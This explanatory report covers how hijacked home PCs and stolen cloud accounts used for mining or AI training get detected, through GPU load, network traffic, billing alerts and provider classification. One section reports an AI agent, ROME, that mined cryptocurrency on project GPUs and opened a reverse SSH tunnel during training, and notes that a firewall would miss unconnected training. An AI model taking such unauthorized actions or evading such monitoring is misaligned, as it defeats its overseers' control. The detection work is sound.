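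The 15% is an average over several speeds. At an average of 22 hashes a second, almost a third of people noticed something, compared with about 10% at 7.5 hashes a second. Most of those who noticed had graphics cards more than five years old or graphics units built into the processor. Even the faster setting used only about half of the researchers' own GTX 1080, so a training job at full speed would probably be more noticeable, at least while the owner is using the card.

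### From a symptom to its cause

Noticing that a computer is slow or loud is much easier than finding out why. In a second experiment, Belkin and colleagues told 80 volunteers that someone would try to steal money from them and asked them to find out how. Each volunteer opened five websites, one of which was mining. The miner was found by 22 of the 40 volunteers whose processor it used, but by only one of the 40 whose graphics card it used, a person with a high level of technical knowledge.

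These volunteers knew that something was wrong and had only five pages to search, whereas an ordinary owner has dozens of programs running and no warning. The graphics-card miner, however, was a throttled script with disguised code on a web page. A training program has to run on the computer itself, where its files and its use of the card are easier to inspect. The 2.5% success rate shows that people are bad at searching for an unexplained load on the graphics card, but it doesn't estimate how many would find a training job.

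The ESEA case is a real example of the same gap. Members paid a monthly fee to play on the company's servers and had to install its anti-cheat software, which had full access to their computers. The hidden Bitcoin miner came in that software. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* alleged that it ran from 12 to 30 April 2013, while the company gave a start date of 13 or 14 April in its accounts of the incident.

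According to the complaint, the miner ran only when players were away from their computers, which it detected partly from mouse movement. It therefore caused little slowdown during games, and often nobody was there to hear the fans. Players still noticed it. KitGuru's *ESEA server client is infected with Bitcoin mining malware* reports that users had been describing unusually high graphics-card loads at idle since mid-April. The Hacker News' *Bitcoin mining malware found in E-Sports Entertainment (ESEA) software* also reports frequent crashes and temperatures above 90°C, and some players said their cards had been damaged.

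The explanation came about two weeks later. CIO Australia credits it to a user called Unisolz, who examined the software around 1 May and found a program for mining on graphics cards. PC Gamer's *ESEA release malware into public client, forcing users to farm Bitcoins* credits it to another user, ENJOY ESEA SHEEP, who had seen his idle card running at over 90% utilization for two days. Before either user posted, players had complained on the company's forum about antivirus warnings, so some security software had flagged the program before players knew what it did.

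Even then, the company's first explanation was wrong. A co-founder, Eric Thunberg, said that test code intended for an April Fool's joke had been switched on by accident for 48 hours and had earned about $280. After users pointed out that their antivirus warnings went back further, he acknowledged two weeks of mining and about $3,600. The company later blamed an employee and put the total at $3,713.55. The Register's *Gaming co ESEA hit by $1m fine for hidden Bitcoin mining enslaver* (2013) reported that the miner had reached 14,000 PCs. That is about 27 cents per PC. ESEA agreed to a $1 million settlement and had to pay $325,000 of it immediately. The company and Thunberg denied the state's allegations.

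Most owners would probably take longer than two weeks to notice such a job. Competitive gamers are more likely than most people to watch their graphics card's load and temperature, and thousands of them shared a forum where they could compare symptoms. The same job on a family computer could run much longer, especially if it ran at night.

A suspicious owner can open Windows' Task Manager, which lists how much each program is using the graphics card. If an intruder has falsified the list or hidden the job inside a familiar program, a smart plug that measures the computer's power use provides an independent check. On a desktop like the one Rahman and Tajdari measured, 48 watts at three in the morning is consistent with an idle computer, while 367 watts means it is under heavy load. The plug can't identify the program, and even an accurate list may show only "python.exe", which could be anything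 from a photo organizer to a training run.

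## Network traffic from mining and from shared training

An intruder can hide a program from the computer's owner, but a mining program still has to contact its pool, and computers that train a model together still have to exchange data. This traffic passes through a home router or company firewall, a separate device that the intruder may not control. Encryption hides the contents of each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, but the router or firewall can still record its size, timing and destination address. Training on a single computer produces much less traffic to record, because it needs the network only at the start and the end.

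### Messages between a miner and its pool

Most miners and pools exchange jobs and results through Stratum, a protocol of short text messages. Veselý and Žádník (2019) explain in *How to Detect Cryptocurrency Miners?* that the miner first logs in to the pool's server with a username and password. The connection then stays open while the miner works.

Anyone monitoring an unencrypted connection can read these messages. The username is sometimes the cryptocurrency address to which the pool sends the earnings, and sometimes includes an email address, so it can help investigators identify whoever is behind the miner. The port number, which normally indicates the type of service, is less useful because each pool chooses its own. Many choose ports meant for web pages or email because firewalls usually let those through.

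Veselý and Žádník cite an analysis by D'Herdt in which miners often exchanged messages with their server every 30 to 100 seconds. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from mining seven cryptocurrencies at the gateway of a test network. For every currency except Bitcoin, direct connections to pools produced between 13 packets a minute (Ravencoin) and 60 (Conflux). More than half of the mining packets were 105 to 110 bytes long, and most of the others were 80 bytes or less.

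At 100 bytes per packet, 30 days of nonstop mining would produce 60 to 260 MB of traffic. An hour of high-definition video uses several times as much. The Bitcoin recording had many more packets, 974 a minute, but that is only about 4 GB a month.

### Recognizing miners in encrypted traffic

A company can block the addresses of known mining pools and search unencrypted traffic for Stratum messages. Both methods have become less effective because pools change their addresses, some miners connect through an intermediary, and most pools now offer encryption. Newer detectors therefore rely on the size and timing of packets.

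CryptoCatch, a detector built by Shi and colleagues, divides each connection into groups of ten packets and computes statistics for each group, such as the total size and how regular the packet lengths are. A classifier made of decision trees then labels each group as mining or other traffic. In the laboratory, it scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. A second classifier correctly identified the currency being mined 99.39% of the time.

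The results were worse on six hours of traffic from a university campus. Of 28,074 encrypted connections, 150 came from miners. At its more sensitive setting, the classifier found 132 of these, or 88%, and wrongly flagged 3.85% of the non-mining connections. That is about 1,075 false alarms, so only one alarm in nine was correct.

CryptoCatch then removed all of these false alarms by contacting the suspicious addresses. It sends each one the greeting a miner would send and checks whether the reply has the format of a Stratum message. When Shi and colleagues tried this on 149 known pool addresses, 147 replied. The other two belonged to browser-mining services, which apparently answer only clients with a registered key.

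Shared training has no standard protocol that an investigator could test for in this way. The computer at the other end may be another hijacked PC that answers only members of its own group. A training detector with CryptoCatch's false-positive rate would therefore need another way to check its alarms.

Regular timing can also reveal a miner. *Enhancing DeCrypto* (Koumar, Plný and Čejka, 2023) tested whether connections between the same two addresses recur at steady intervals, using *CESNET-MINER22* (2022), a public collection of about 3.1 million connection records from the Czech national research network. With 15 minutes of records at a time, the detector found 89% of the mining, and 95% of its alarms were correct. With 24 hours of records, the figures fell to 74% and 83%. The paper also claims 100% precision, meaning no false alarms, but the precision in its results ranges from 83 to 96%.

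A virtual private network (VPN) makes detection harder by sending all of a computer's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to an intermediary, which hides the pool's address and changes the packets. Caprolu, Raponi and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptomining Makes Noise*, recorded cryptocurrency programs on a laptop with and without two commercial VPNs. In the Monero recordings, one VPN raised the median incoming packet size from 66 to 1,433 bytes and lowered the median outgoing packet size from 1,242 to 131 bytes.

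Caprolu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.96 for their classifier. The legitimate traffic in their data came from Skype calls, YouTube videos and office work, so the score may not hold in a household with online games, backups and file sharing. They define the attack as any unauthorized use of someone else's computing resources for profit, which could include AI training, but they trained the classifier to recognize only cryptocurrency programs.

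### The firewall alerts about ROME

Firewall alerts about mining have also exposed an AI system that was acting without permission. The system, ROME, is an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and run code. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) attributes it to Alibaba's research team, and *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by its developers, describes the incident. They were training ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

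The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the developers compared the times of the alerts with their training logs, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the relevant commands itself.

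The agent ROME used some of the graphics cards assigned to the project to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a tunnel is an encrypted connection that starts inside a network and lets an outside computer get in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. None of ROME's task instructions included mining or opening a tunnel.

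The account is credible because the developers had the logs and what they report doesn't make them look good. But it is only a few paragraphs long and omits the currency, the amount of traffic, how long the mining lasted and whether it earned anything, so it is little help in judging how small a mining job the firewall could detect. The developers call the behavior a side effect of reinforcement learning but don't explain how mining could have improved the agent's score.

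The firewall detected the mining because the agent connected to a mining pool outside the network. If the agent had instead used the same cards to train a model on data already stored on the servers, it would not have needed that connection, and the firewall might have reported nothing. Even with the alerts, the developers needed the training logs to identify the program responsible. A household that received the same alert would usually have no such logs.

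### What computers send when they train together

Computers that train a shared model send each other the initial model, training text, gradients or parameter changes, and checkpoints. The gradients or parameter changes usually matter most, because every computer has to keep sending them throughout the run. Their volume is

data sent = parameters × bits per value ÷ 8 × number of synchronizations,

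where dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes.

For a model with one billion parameters at 16 bits each, one exchange is 2 GB. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. At an upload speed of 20 megabits a second (Mbit/s), sending 2 GB takes 800 seconds. If a training step takes ten seconds and the computers synchronize after every step, the graphics card would be busy about 1% of the time, and the computer would upload 6.4 TB in 30 days.

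The run becomes practical if the computers synchronize only once every 500 steps and round each value to 4 bits. Each exchange is then 0.5 GB and takes 200 seconds to send. With an exchange every 5,000 seconds, or about 17 times a day, each computer uploads about 260 GB in 30 days. An average American household uploads very roughly 50 GB a month, so the run would increase its upload about sixfold.

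The total depends heavily on how long a step takes. The home card described earlier finishes a small batch in 0.8 seconds, so 500 steps take less than 7 minutes. A computer that synchronizes every 500 steps would therefore make 216 exchanges a day and upload 3.2 TB a month. The total also depends on how the computers combine their changes. Each computer uploads its changes once per exchange if they use a central server, and almost twice as much if they pass the changes around in a ring.

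The table compares the 260 GB example with other traffic over 30 days. It assumes a central server and a card that processes 5,000 tokens a second.

| Traffic | Direction | Volume in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | download | 2 GB, once |
| Training text | download | 26 GB |
| This computer's parameter changes | upload | 260 GB |
| Combined changes from the whole group | download | 260 GB |
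| One full checkpoint a day | upload | 360 GB |
| Nonstop mining of most currencies | both | 0.06–0.26 GB |

Checkpoints are the largest upload in this example, but only one computer in the group would have to send them. Each of the others would still exchange at least a thousand times as much data as a typical miner.

Training only a small set of added parameters removes most of this difference. For a 7-billion-parameter model with added parameters equal to 1% of its size, each exchange is 35 MB at 4 bits per value. At 17 exchanges a day, the computer uploads 18 GB in 30 days. That is still about 70 times as much as a busy miner uploads, but many families would upload more than that by backing up their phones.

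Some shared projects leave all the training to a central server. Ryabinin and Gusev mention Leela Chess Zero, a chess program for which volunteers' computers play practice games and the server trains the model on the results. A computer used this way does only inference. It downloads each new version of the model and uploads comparatively little, so its traffic resembles that of a household that streams films and installs game updates.

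### Training with fewer exchanges

In ordinary shared training, the computers average their gradients after every step, so their copies of the model stay identical. Low-communication training lets the copies differ for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each computer starts with the same parameters, trains on its own share of the text for, say, 500 steps, and then sends the change in its parameters.

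The group averages these differences, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared model. This optimizer also factors in the direction of earlier updates, which smooths out some of the variation between the computers' results. Each computer then downloads the updated model and begins another 500 steps.

Averaging works as long as the copies' weights haven't diverged too far. The copies all start with the same weights and learn from similar text, so after a few hundred steps their weights have mostly changed in compatible ways. In the original experiments, which used eight workers and models of up to 400 million parameters, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating one five-hundredth as much.

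Later versions also change when data is sent and how much. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, synchronizes one part of the model at a time while training continues. A router would then record a series of smaller transfers instead of one large burst. SparseLoCo sends only the largest 1 to 3% of the changes, rounded to 2 bits each. Each computer has to store the unsent changes and add them to later ones, which takes extra memory.

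For the billion-parameter model, 2% of the changes is 20 million values. If each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, an exchange is 35 MB. The monthly upload falls from 260 GB to 18 GB, the same as for the added parameters above. An internet provider that looked only for unusually large uploads would miss such a run.

### Training runs over the internet

Kryś and colleagues report that by mid-2025, two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Prime Intellect's model, INTELLECT-1, ran on up to 14 servers at once, each with eight H100 data-centre GPUs. The servers synchronized every 38 minutes. They spent 83 to 96% of their time computing and most of the rest exchanging data.

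A home connection would have been too slow for INTELLECT-1's training run. Its servers sent 8 bits per parameter, or about 10 GB per exchange. Sending that much at 20 Mbit/s would take 67 minutes, nearly twice as long as the training between exchanges.

In 2025, Nous Research began a larger run on its Psyche network, training a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience. Covenant-72B, completed in 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its organizers used SparseLoCo and let participants join without approval. The last column of the table is based on 16 bytes per parameter, as in ordinary mixed-precision training.

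| Run | Parameters | Memory for one full copy during training |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 160 GB |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 640 GB |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1,150 GB |

These runs are good evidence that computers can train a large model together over the internet, but the runs needed data-centre cards. A typical gaming PC has 8 or 12 GB of VRAM, so with the same methods, a group of hijacked home PCs could train only a model small enough to fit on each card.

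The quality of the resulting models is harder to judge. Kryś and colleagues note that the 10-billion-parameter models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, although the main aim of these runs was to show that such training was possible. They also cite an evaluation in which a later model, INTELLECT-2, appeared to do worse than the model it started from. It is unclear whether decentralized training or something else in the process caused this.

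Hijacked PCs could train a larger model by dividing it among themselves, as Learning@home does, but they would have to exchange intermediate results continuously. Ryabinin and Gusev designed Learning@home for connections that send and receive 100 Mbit/s, with delays of 20 to 250 milliseconds and 0.33% packet loss. A PC that uploads at 20 Mbit/s has a fifth of that upload speed. Slow or throttled PCs can also delay the others.

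### What a router, internet provider or firewall can record

A home router handles each device's traffic separately, and some models show the owner a monthly total for each device. An internet provider usually sees the whole household behind a single address, so it can't easily tell whether a PC or a security camera sent the data. A company firewall can often link traffic to a particular laptop and its user. All three can record how much data goes out, how that compares with how much comes in, when it is sent and where it goes.

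None of these four measurements is unique to training. The table compares the 260 GB example with some common household traffic.

| Traffic | Upload in 30 days | Timing | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training | 260 GB | a burst about every 83 minutes, day and night | one server or the other participants |
| Security camera sending 1 Mbit/s | 324 GB | constant | usually one company's servers |
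| First backup of a large photo collection | often hundreds of GB | nearly constant for days, then occasional | a backup company's servers |
| File sharing | almost nothing to several TB | irregular | many home connections |

The ratio of upload to download helps rule out some explanations. A computer in the training example sends and receives nearly equal amounts of data, whereas a family that mostly watches films downloads far more than it uploads, and a camera or a backup mainly uploads. File sharing is harder to rule out because its uploads and downloads can also be balanced.

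File sharing can also resemble training in how computers find each other. Learning@home and BitTorrent, a popular file-sharing protocol, both use Kademlia, a lookup system with no central server. A firewall rule that matched Kademlia messages would therefore flag many people who were only sharing files.

The size of the exchanges may be a better clue. In the simplest form of low-communication training, the computer sends the same number of parameter changes at the same precision every time, so each burst in the example is close to 0.5 GB. A backup program may also run on a schedule, but the amount it sends depends on which files have changed. Nobody has published a test of how well this difference distinguishes training from backups in real homes, and methods that send the model in parts would make the clue weaker.

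Detectors that look for regular timing would need much longer recordings to find shared training than to find mining. Koumar and colleagues' detector needs at least ten records for each pair of addresses. If each exchange produces one record, collecting ten at 83-minute intervals takes 12.5 hours. The 15 minutes of data that worked best for mining would contain at most one exchange. Even INTELLECT-1's shorter interval of 38 minutes would require nearly 6 hours of data. Kryś and colleagues add that participants could lengthen the interval to obscure the pattern.

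When a group's computers use different internet providers, each provider also sees only part of the group. Kryś and colleagues describe the same problem for cloud companies. Data volumes and addresses could reveal a training run split among several cloud companies, but only if those companies share information.

Cloud companies can combine network traffic with other measurements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from network, power and graphics-card readings. Accuracy falls when the training is spread across several providers, and Ansari found no systematic tests of the classifiers against deliberate disguises.

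Official reporting rules have not been written for home computers either. A 2023 US executive order required reporting of computing clusters that had more than 100 gigabits a second of network bandwidth and met other conditions. That threshold is 5,000 times the upload speed of the home connection in the example. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

Companies have the best chance of detecting shared training from network traffic, because they know what each computer is for. An office laptop normally exchanges data with the company's own servers and a limited number of online services. If a receptionist's laptop sends 0.5 GB to a group of home connections every 83 minutes all night, the security team has good reason to examine the laptop, even if it can't read the data. The addresses of those home connections could also lead the team to other hijacked computers.

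A company can also allow its computers to connect only to approved addresses. This would stop an intruder from synchronizing a shared run directly with outside computers, but a job training alone would continue.

The owner of a home PC can check the router's traffic total for each device. If the PC has uploaded far more than usual, the owner can pause any backup or file-sharing program and see whether the traffic stops. Traffic that continues is worth investigating, although someone in the house may have volunteered the PC for a shared training project.

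## Alerts, quotas and bills in stolen cloud accounts

A cloud provider records every launch of a rented machine and meters its use. An intruder who controls the machine may falsify its graphics-card readings but can't alter the provider's records. A stolen cloud account therefore leaves much better evidence than a hijacked home PC, but it is hard to get someone to look at that evidence before the training is finished.

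### From the first login to the invoice

The table lists the events that theft of GPU time usually causes, roughly in order. The delays are order-of-magnitude estimates because they depend on the provider and on which alerts the customer has switched on.

| Event | Who can notice it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Login from an unfamiliar place | provider's threat detection, customer's security team | minutes |
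| New administrator or access key | provider's threat detection, customer's security team | minutes |
| Request for a larger GPU quota | provider, then customer | none for the provider |
| Failed or successful launch of a GPU machine | provider, customer's security team | minutes |
| Running charges | customer, through budget and cost alerts | hours to a day or more |
| Invoice | customer's accounts department | up to a month |

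The login can look ordinary because the stolen password or key is valid. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* attributes 83% of compromises to compromised identities. A provider can compare the login's location, time and device with the account's history, but a careful intruder's login differs little from the usual ones. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts.

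Permission changes are stronger evidence because most companies rarely create a new administrator, and the security team can ask the person whose name is on the change whether they made it.

A quota is the provider's limit on how many machines of each type an account may run. For large GPUs the default is often zero or close to it, so an intruder may have to request an increase before renting any. The provider can approve the request automatically or have an employee review it, and the employee can call the customer before any GPU runs.

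Charges appear after the use itself because providers meter use continuously but usually calculate costs in batches. Budget alerts, sent when spending passes an amount the customer has chosen, have to wait for those calculations. So do cost-anomaly alerts, sent when spending departs from its usual pattern.

A budget alert doesn't normally stop usage. Tom's Hardware describes a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap who woke up to an $18,000 bill after an attacker used a forgotten public key to send 60,000 requests. Another user reported that their bill grew from $44,000 to $128,000 after they paused the service. Charges for earlier use may still have been arriving, or the pause may not have stopped the requests.

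Alerts must also reach the right person. Google Cloud customers can name separate contacts for security, billing and operations, according to IT Brief New Zealand. But in an earlier series of mining attacks, intruders used hijacked privileged accounts to add their own accounts as billing contacts. The Hacker News' *TRIPLESTRENGTH Hits Cloud for Cryptojacking, On-Premises Systems for Ransomware* (2025) reports that Google responded with better logging of sensitive billing actions. A company that relies on budget alerts should also send them to an address that nobody can change from inside the cloud account.

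### Eight GPUs for five minutes

One intruder is known to have rented GPUs in a victim's name and prepared a script for training a model on them. Sysdig observed the attack on 28 November 2025, and *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs it. The victim, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) customer, had left access keys in publicly readable storage.

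| Time since the theft of the keys | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | The intruder rewrites a small program in the account and uses its permissions to become an administrator |
| 11 minutes | The intruder creates a new administrator called "backdoor-admin" |
| 58 minutes | The intruder starts calling AI models at the victim's expense |
| 1 hour 42 minutes | Five attempts to launch a larger GPU machine fail, and the intruder launches one with eight A100 GPUs |
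| 1 hour 51 minutes | The intruder loses access |

The eight-GPU machine cost $32.77 an hour, but the intruder shut it down after five minutes, for reasons Brucato and Clark couldn't establish. The rental therefore cost about $2.73, too little for any budget alert to pick up.

The earlier attempts failed only by luck, because AWS had no free machines of that type to rent out and returned an "Insufficient capacity" error. If machines had been available, the intruder would have been running newer and faster GPUs.

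Brucato and Clark found the training script in the victim's storage. It would have launched a machine of the same type, installed CUDA, PyTorch and several training libraries, and then started training a model with 12 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training would need 192 GB before activations, so the job could fit in the machine's 320 GB of VRAM if split across all eight cards.

The script would probably have failed, though. It was supposed to download its training program from a GitHub page under the name of the AI company Anthropic, but that page doesn't exist. The script would have continued after the failed download and tried to start the missing program. It also had no step for fetching training text. Brucato and Clark take the invented page as a sign that a language model wrote the script. They don't report that it ever ran.

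There is therefore no evidence that any training took place. Brucato and Clark say in their introduction that the GPUs were launched "for model training", but they later call the intruder's goal unclear and mention reselling access to the machine as another possibility. The script would also have opened a public page for controlling the machine, which would suit a reseller and would have kept working after the victim cancelled the stolen keys.

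The best warnings came before the launch. The new administrator appeared an hour and a half earlier, and most of the alerts Sysdig recommends for such an attack cover permission changes and searches through the account, not GPUs. The intruder made these events harder to connect by changing internet address with every request and spreading the work over 19 identities. Sysdig sells the alerts it recommends, but it also suggests a rule that AWS customers can set without an extra product. The rule blocks every machine type the company hasn't approved, which can include large GPUs at no loss to a company that never uses them.

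### Stolen models and rented GPUs

*The Rise of LLMJacking* reports much larger sums. Google's threat researchers and its incident-response business, Mandiant, published it on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Mandiant had responded to several cases that year in finance, retail, technology and transportation. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached a total of $1 million at some organizations before they cut off the intruders, according to figures quoted in Infosecurity Magazine.

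These figures don't show how much anybody spent on training. Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for stolen access to hosted models, but Google's description also includes renting GPUs, and the published totals don't separate the two. Stolen model access allows only inference, which the victim pays for by the token. To train a model of their choosing, attackers need control of a machine, which usually means renting GPUs.

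Judging by the prices, model access probably accounts for most of the money. At $32.77 an hour per eight-GPU machine, $100,000 would rent 127 machines, or about 1,000 GPUs, for a day. Sysdig's intruder couldn't get even one machine of the type it tried first, but there is no such shortage of model calls. In one of Google's cases, an intruder made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, about $2 per call. The stolen keys supplied Jet Night, an underground service that sold unlimited access to AI models for about $60 a month.

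Intruders can also make calls far faster than anyone can rent machines. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a May 2026 case in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limits slowed them. CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated, did not give the final bill. TechRadar wrote that running up $100,000 takes "minutes", but in the passage it quotes, Google says only that the charges accumulate quickly.

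Mandiant found one intruder who sought GPUs directly. According to ITmedia, a developer had accidentally exposed a GitHub access token, and the intruder used it to get into the company's Google Cloud account. The intruder requested a larger quota of NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPUs, launched several large machines and kept them running at the victim's expense. ITmedia describes the intruder's system as a set of AI agents, along with software that searched the victim's data for material to give a model. This is inference work. The same machines could have trained a model, but nothing in ITmedia's report suggests that they did.

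Espionage groups have also run their own models on stolen machines. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, reports that Google suspects UNC6508 of doing this. UNC6508 is a China-linked group that has targeted academic, medical and military research organizations in North America. Running a model on a victim's machine keeps an AI company from seeing the intruder's questions. Intruders could train models on stolen machines for the same reason.

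In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders turned on AI services that were off when they broke in. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorized activation of an AI service as a serious security incident. A request for GPU quota in an account that has never used GPUs deserves the same treatment. Both events are rare in normal use and happen before the large charges begin.

### A mining campaign in the same month

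The mining campaign that AWS detected in November 2025 moved faster than Sysdig's intruder, who needed 102 minutes to get a GPU machine. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* dates its start to 2 November. The attackers used stolen credentials from outside AWS, checked what the accounts allowed them to do, and launched machines. The Hacker News (2025) quotes AWS as saying that miners were running within 10 minutes of the first access.

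Mining is easier to start quickly than training, because the attackers could use whatever machines were available. An intruder who already had the software, model and training text could start much sooner than the one in Sysdig's case, but would still depend on quotas and on the provider having the right machines free.

GuardDuty, the AWS threat-detection service, combined signals from several parts of the victims' accounts into a single alert of critical severity. Many of those signals would also appear if intruders hijacked GPUs for training: the use of stolen credentials from an unfamiliar network, checks of what those credentials permit, and the sudden launch of many machines. A training job wouldn't contact a mining pool or contain known mining software, so GuardDuty would have fewer signals to detect once the machines were running. AWS sells GuardDuty, and the detection of one campaign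 doesn't indicate how many others the service missed.

An alert doesn't end the theft by itself. TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* describes crypto miners who rented groups of GPU machines that could grow automatically and turned on shutdown protection for machines. The victim had to remove that protection before shutting those machines down, while the charges continued. Intruders training AI models could do the same.

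### A billion-parameter model in 33 hours

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and well-run training typically achieves around 40% of that. Eight of them therefore perform

8 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

Training the one-billion-parameter model from earlier on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The machine rented by the intruder Sysdig described would finish in about 1.4 days and cost about $1,100. A single home graphics card would need 46 days.

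The next table shows how far the run would get if somebody stopped it as soon as an alert arrived. The delays are illustrative.

| Alert arrives after | Charges by then | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $8 | under 1% |
| 12 hours | $393 | 36% |
| 24 hours | $786 | 72% |
| 48 hours | $1,094 | 100% |
| 30 days | $1,094 | 100% |

An alert triggered by the launch would stop this run almost at once. An alert based on charges might arrive halfway through the run or after it ends, and the invoice would always arrive too late. Stopping the run doesn't recover what the intruder has already copied, and an intruder who saved a checkpoint elsewhere could continue training on another machine.

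The way a company sets its budget can add much more delay. Suppose a small firm normally spends $1,000 a month and wants an alert at $1,500. If the run starts on the first of the month, it adds $1,094 and ends on the second, with the total still below $1,500. The firm's ordinary spending would not push the total past $1,500 until about the twelfth. A daily budget of $50 works much better, because the firm normally spends about $33 a day and the GPU machine would use up the difference in half an hour. After that, the only delay would be the time the provider takes to calculate the charges.

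A larger company that spends $100,000 a month would have to notice an increase of about 1% in its bill, which probably varies by more than that anyway. A cost-anomaly alert that tracks each type of machine separately could still catch the run, unless the company already rents many A100s.

Adapting an existing model is too quick for most of these alerts to catch. Adjusting all the parameters of a one-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes the eight GPUs about a minute and costs 55 cents. Training only the parameters added to a 7-billion-parameter model, on the same amount of text, takes under five minutes. Loading the software and the model would take longer than the training. For jobs this small, the company has to catch the intruder before the launch or block the launch.

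### Who authorized the job

Mining in a company's cloud account is suspicious in itself, because renting GPUs to mine usually costs more than the coins are worth. Training may be routine there, so the security team has to find out who authorized a given job.

A job's launch record contains the identity that started it, the internet address, the time, the machine type and the region. But if the credentials are stolen, the name on the record belongs to a real employee, so the team also has to ask that employee whether they started the job. A company can make this easier by requiring every GPU job to be labeled with a project and a person responsible for it. An intruder could copy a colleague's label, but the colleague would disown the job when asked.

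This kind of checking is practical even when the rules for choosing which jobs to check are crude. Suppose a company starts 200 GPU jobs a day, or 6,000 a month, and one of them belongs to an intruder. If a rule, such as flagging jobs launched at unusual hours from unfamiliar addresses, caught 1% of the legitimate jobs, it would produce about 60 false alarms a month. Checking them would take two short messages a day, which most companies could manage.

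Many companies are still working out how much AI they will use, so they don't yet know what level of use is normal. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says this makes it the best time for hackers to slip into company accounts unnoticed, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. A company whose GPU bill doubles every few months for legitimate reasons can easily overlook an extra $1,100. Another cause, according to Shivam, is that some companies treat AI use as an IT or finance matter and don't monitor it as a security risk.

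### Classification by the provider

Cloud providers could themselves look for AI training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers verify who their biggest customers are, classify what those customers' machines are doing, and estimate how much computation they use. The proposal was meant to help governments check whether AI companies were following rules on the largest models.

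Cloud providers already have much of the necessary information. Their billing records show which machines a customer has rented and for how long, and Heim and colleagues consider these records difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Providers also record power use and the traffic between machines to keep their data centres running. Some also collect the kind of graphics card readings that the classifiers described earlier use, and could add sensors outside the machine where they don't trust those readings.

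The procedure that Heim and colleagues suggest has four parts:

1. List the machine configurations that are large enough to matter.
2. Record known workloads on each of them.
3. Use the recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier.
4. Ask customers what they intend to run, compare their answers with the classifier's results, and investigate the unclear cases.

Asking customers how they plan to use their GPUs is the most useful part of this method for finding stolen accounts. If a shop has said it rents GPUs only to run a customer-service chatbot and the classifier detects training, either the shop's plans have changed or someone else is using the account. The provider can call the shop to find out which. Detecting training on the account of an AI company that has said it trains models doesn't help show whether the account was stolen.

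Estimating computation is simpler than classifying it. A provider can use billing records alone to calculate the most computation an intruder could have done, whatever its purpose. The eight A100s in Sysdig's case, running at their full rated speed, perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations in five minutes, which is 0.6% of what the billion-parameter run needs. The 12-billion-parameter model in the intruder's script could have processed at most 10 million tokens in that time.

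Heim and colleagues designed the scheme around customers with tens of thousands of AI chips and a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the US government has since dropped. The 33-hour run is more than 800,000 times smaller than that threshold. They also planned to ignore the vast majority of workloads, which keeps the scheme cheap and limits how many customers it affects. Looking for stolen accounts would mean checking many more customers, most of whom have done nothing unusual.

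Errors would then become a bigger problem. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on recordings of more than 3,000 workloads, but the researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A provider that wrongly flagged 5% of 10,000 innocent GPU jobs a day would raise about 500 false alarms daily. An automatic message to the account holder is much milder than a report to the government, so a higher error rate might be acceptable, though customers would soon start ignoring the messages.

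The main objection is privacy. Companies rent machines on the understanding that the provider won't examine their work, and the pattern of a job can reveal business secrets. For example, it can show that a competitor has started training a large model. Heim and colleagues partly accept this objection. They acknowledge that some technical records could expose details of a customer's data, and they reject giving providers direct access to customers' code and data to check workloads.

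Cloud providers already collect most of these records for billing and maintenance, so classification would need little new information, and the terms of service could specify how providers store and use it. If someone needs to verify a more detailed claim, such as which data a company trained on, protected areas in newer chips might eventually let the company prove it without revealing anything else.

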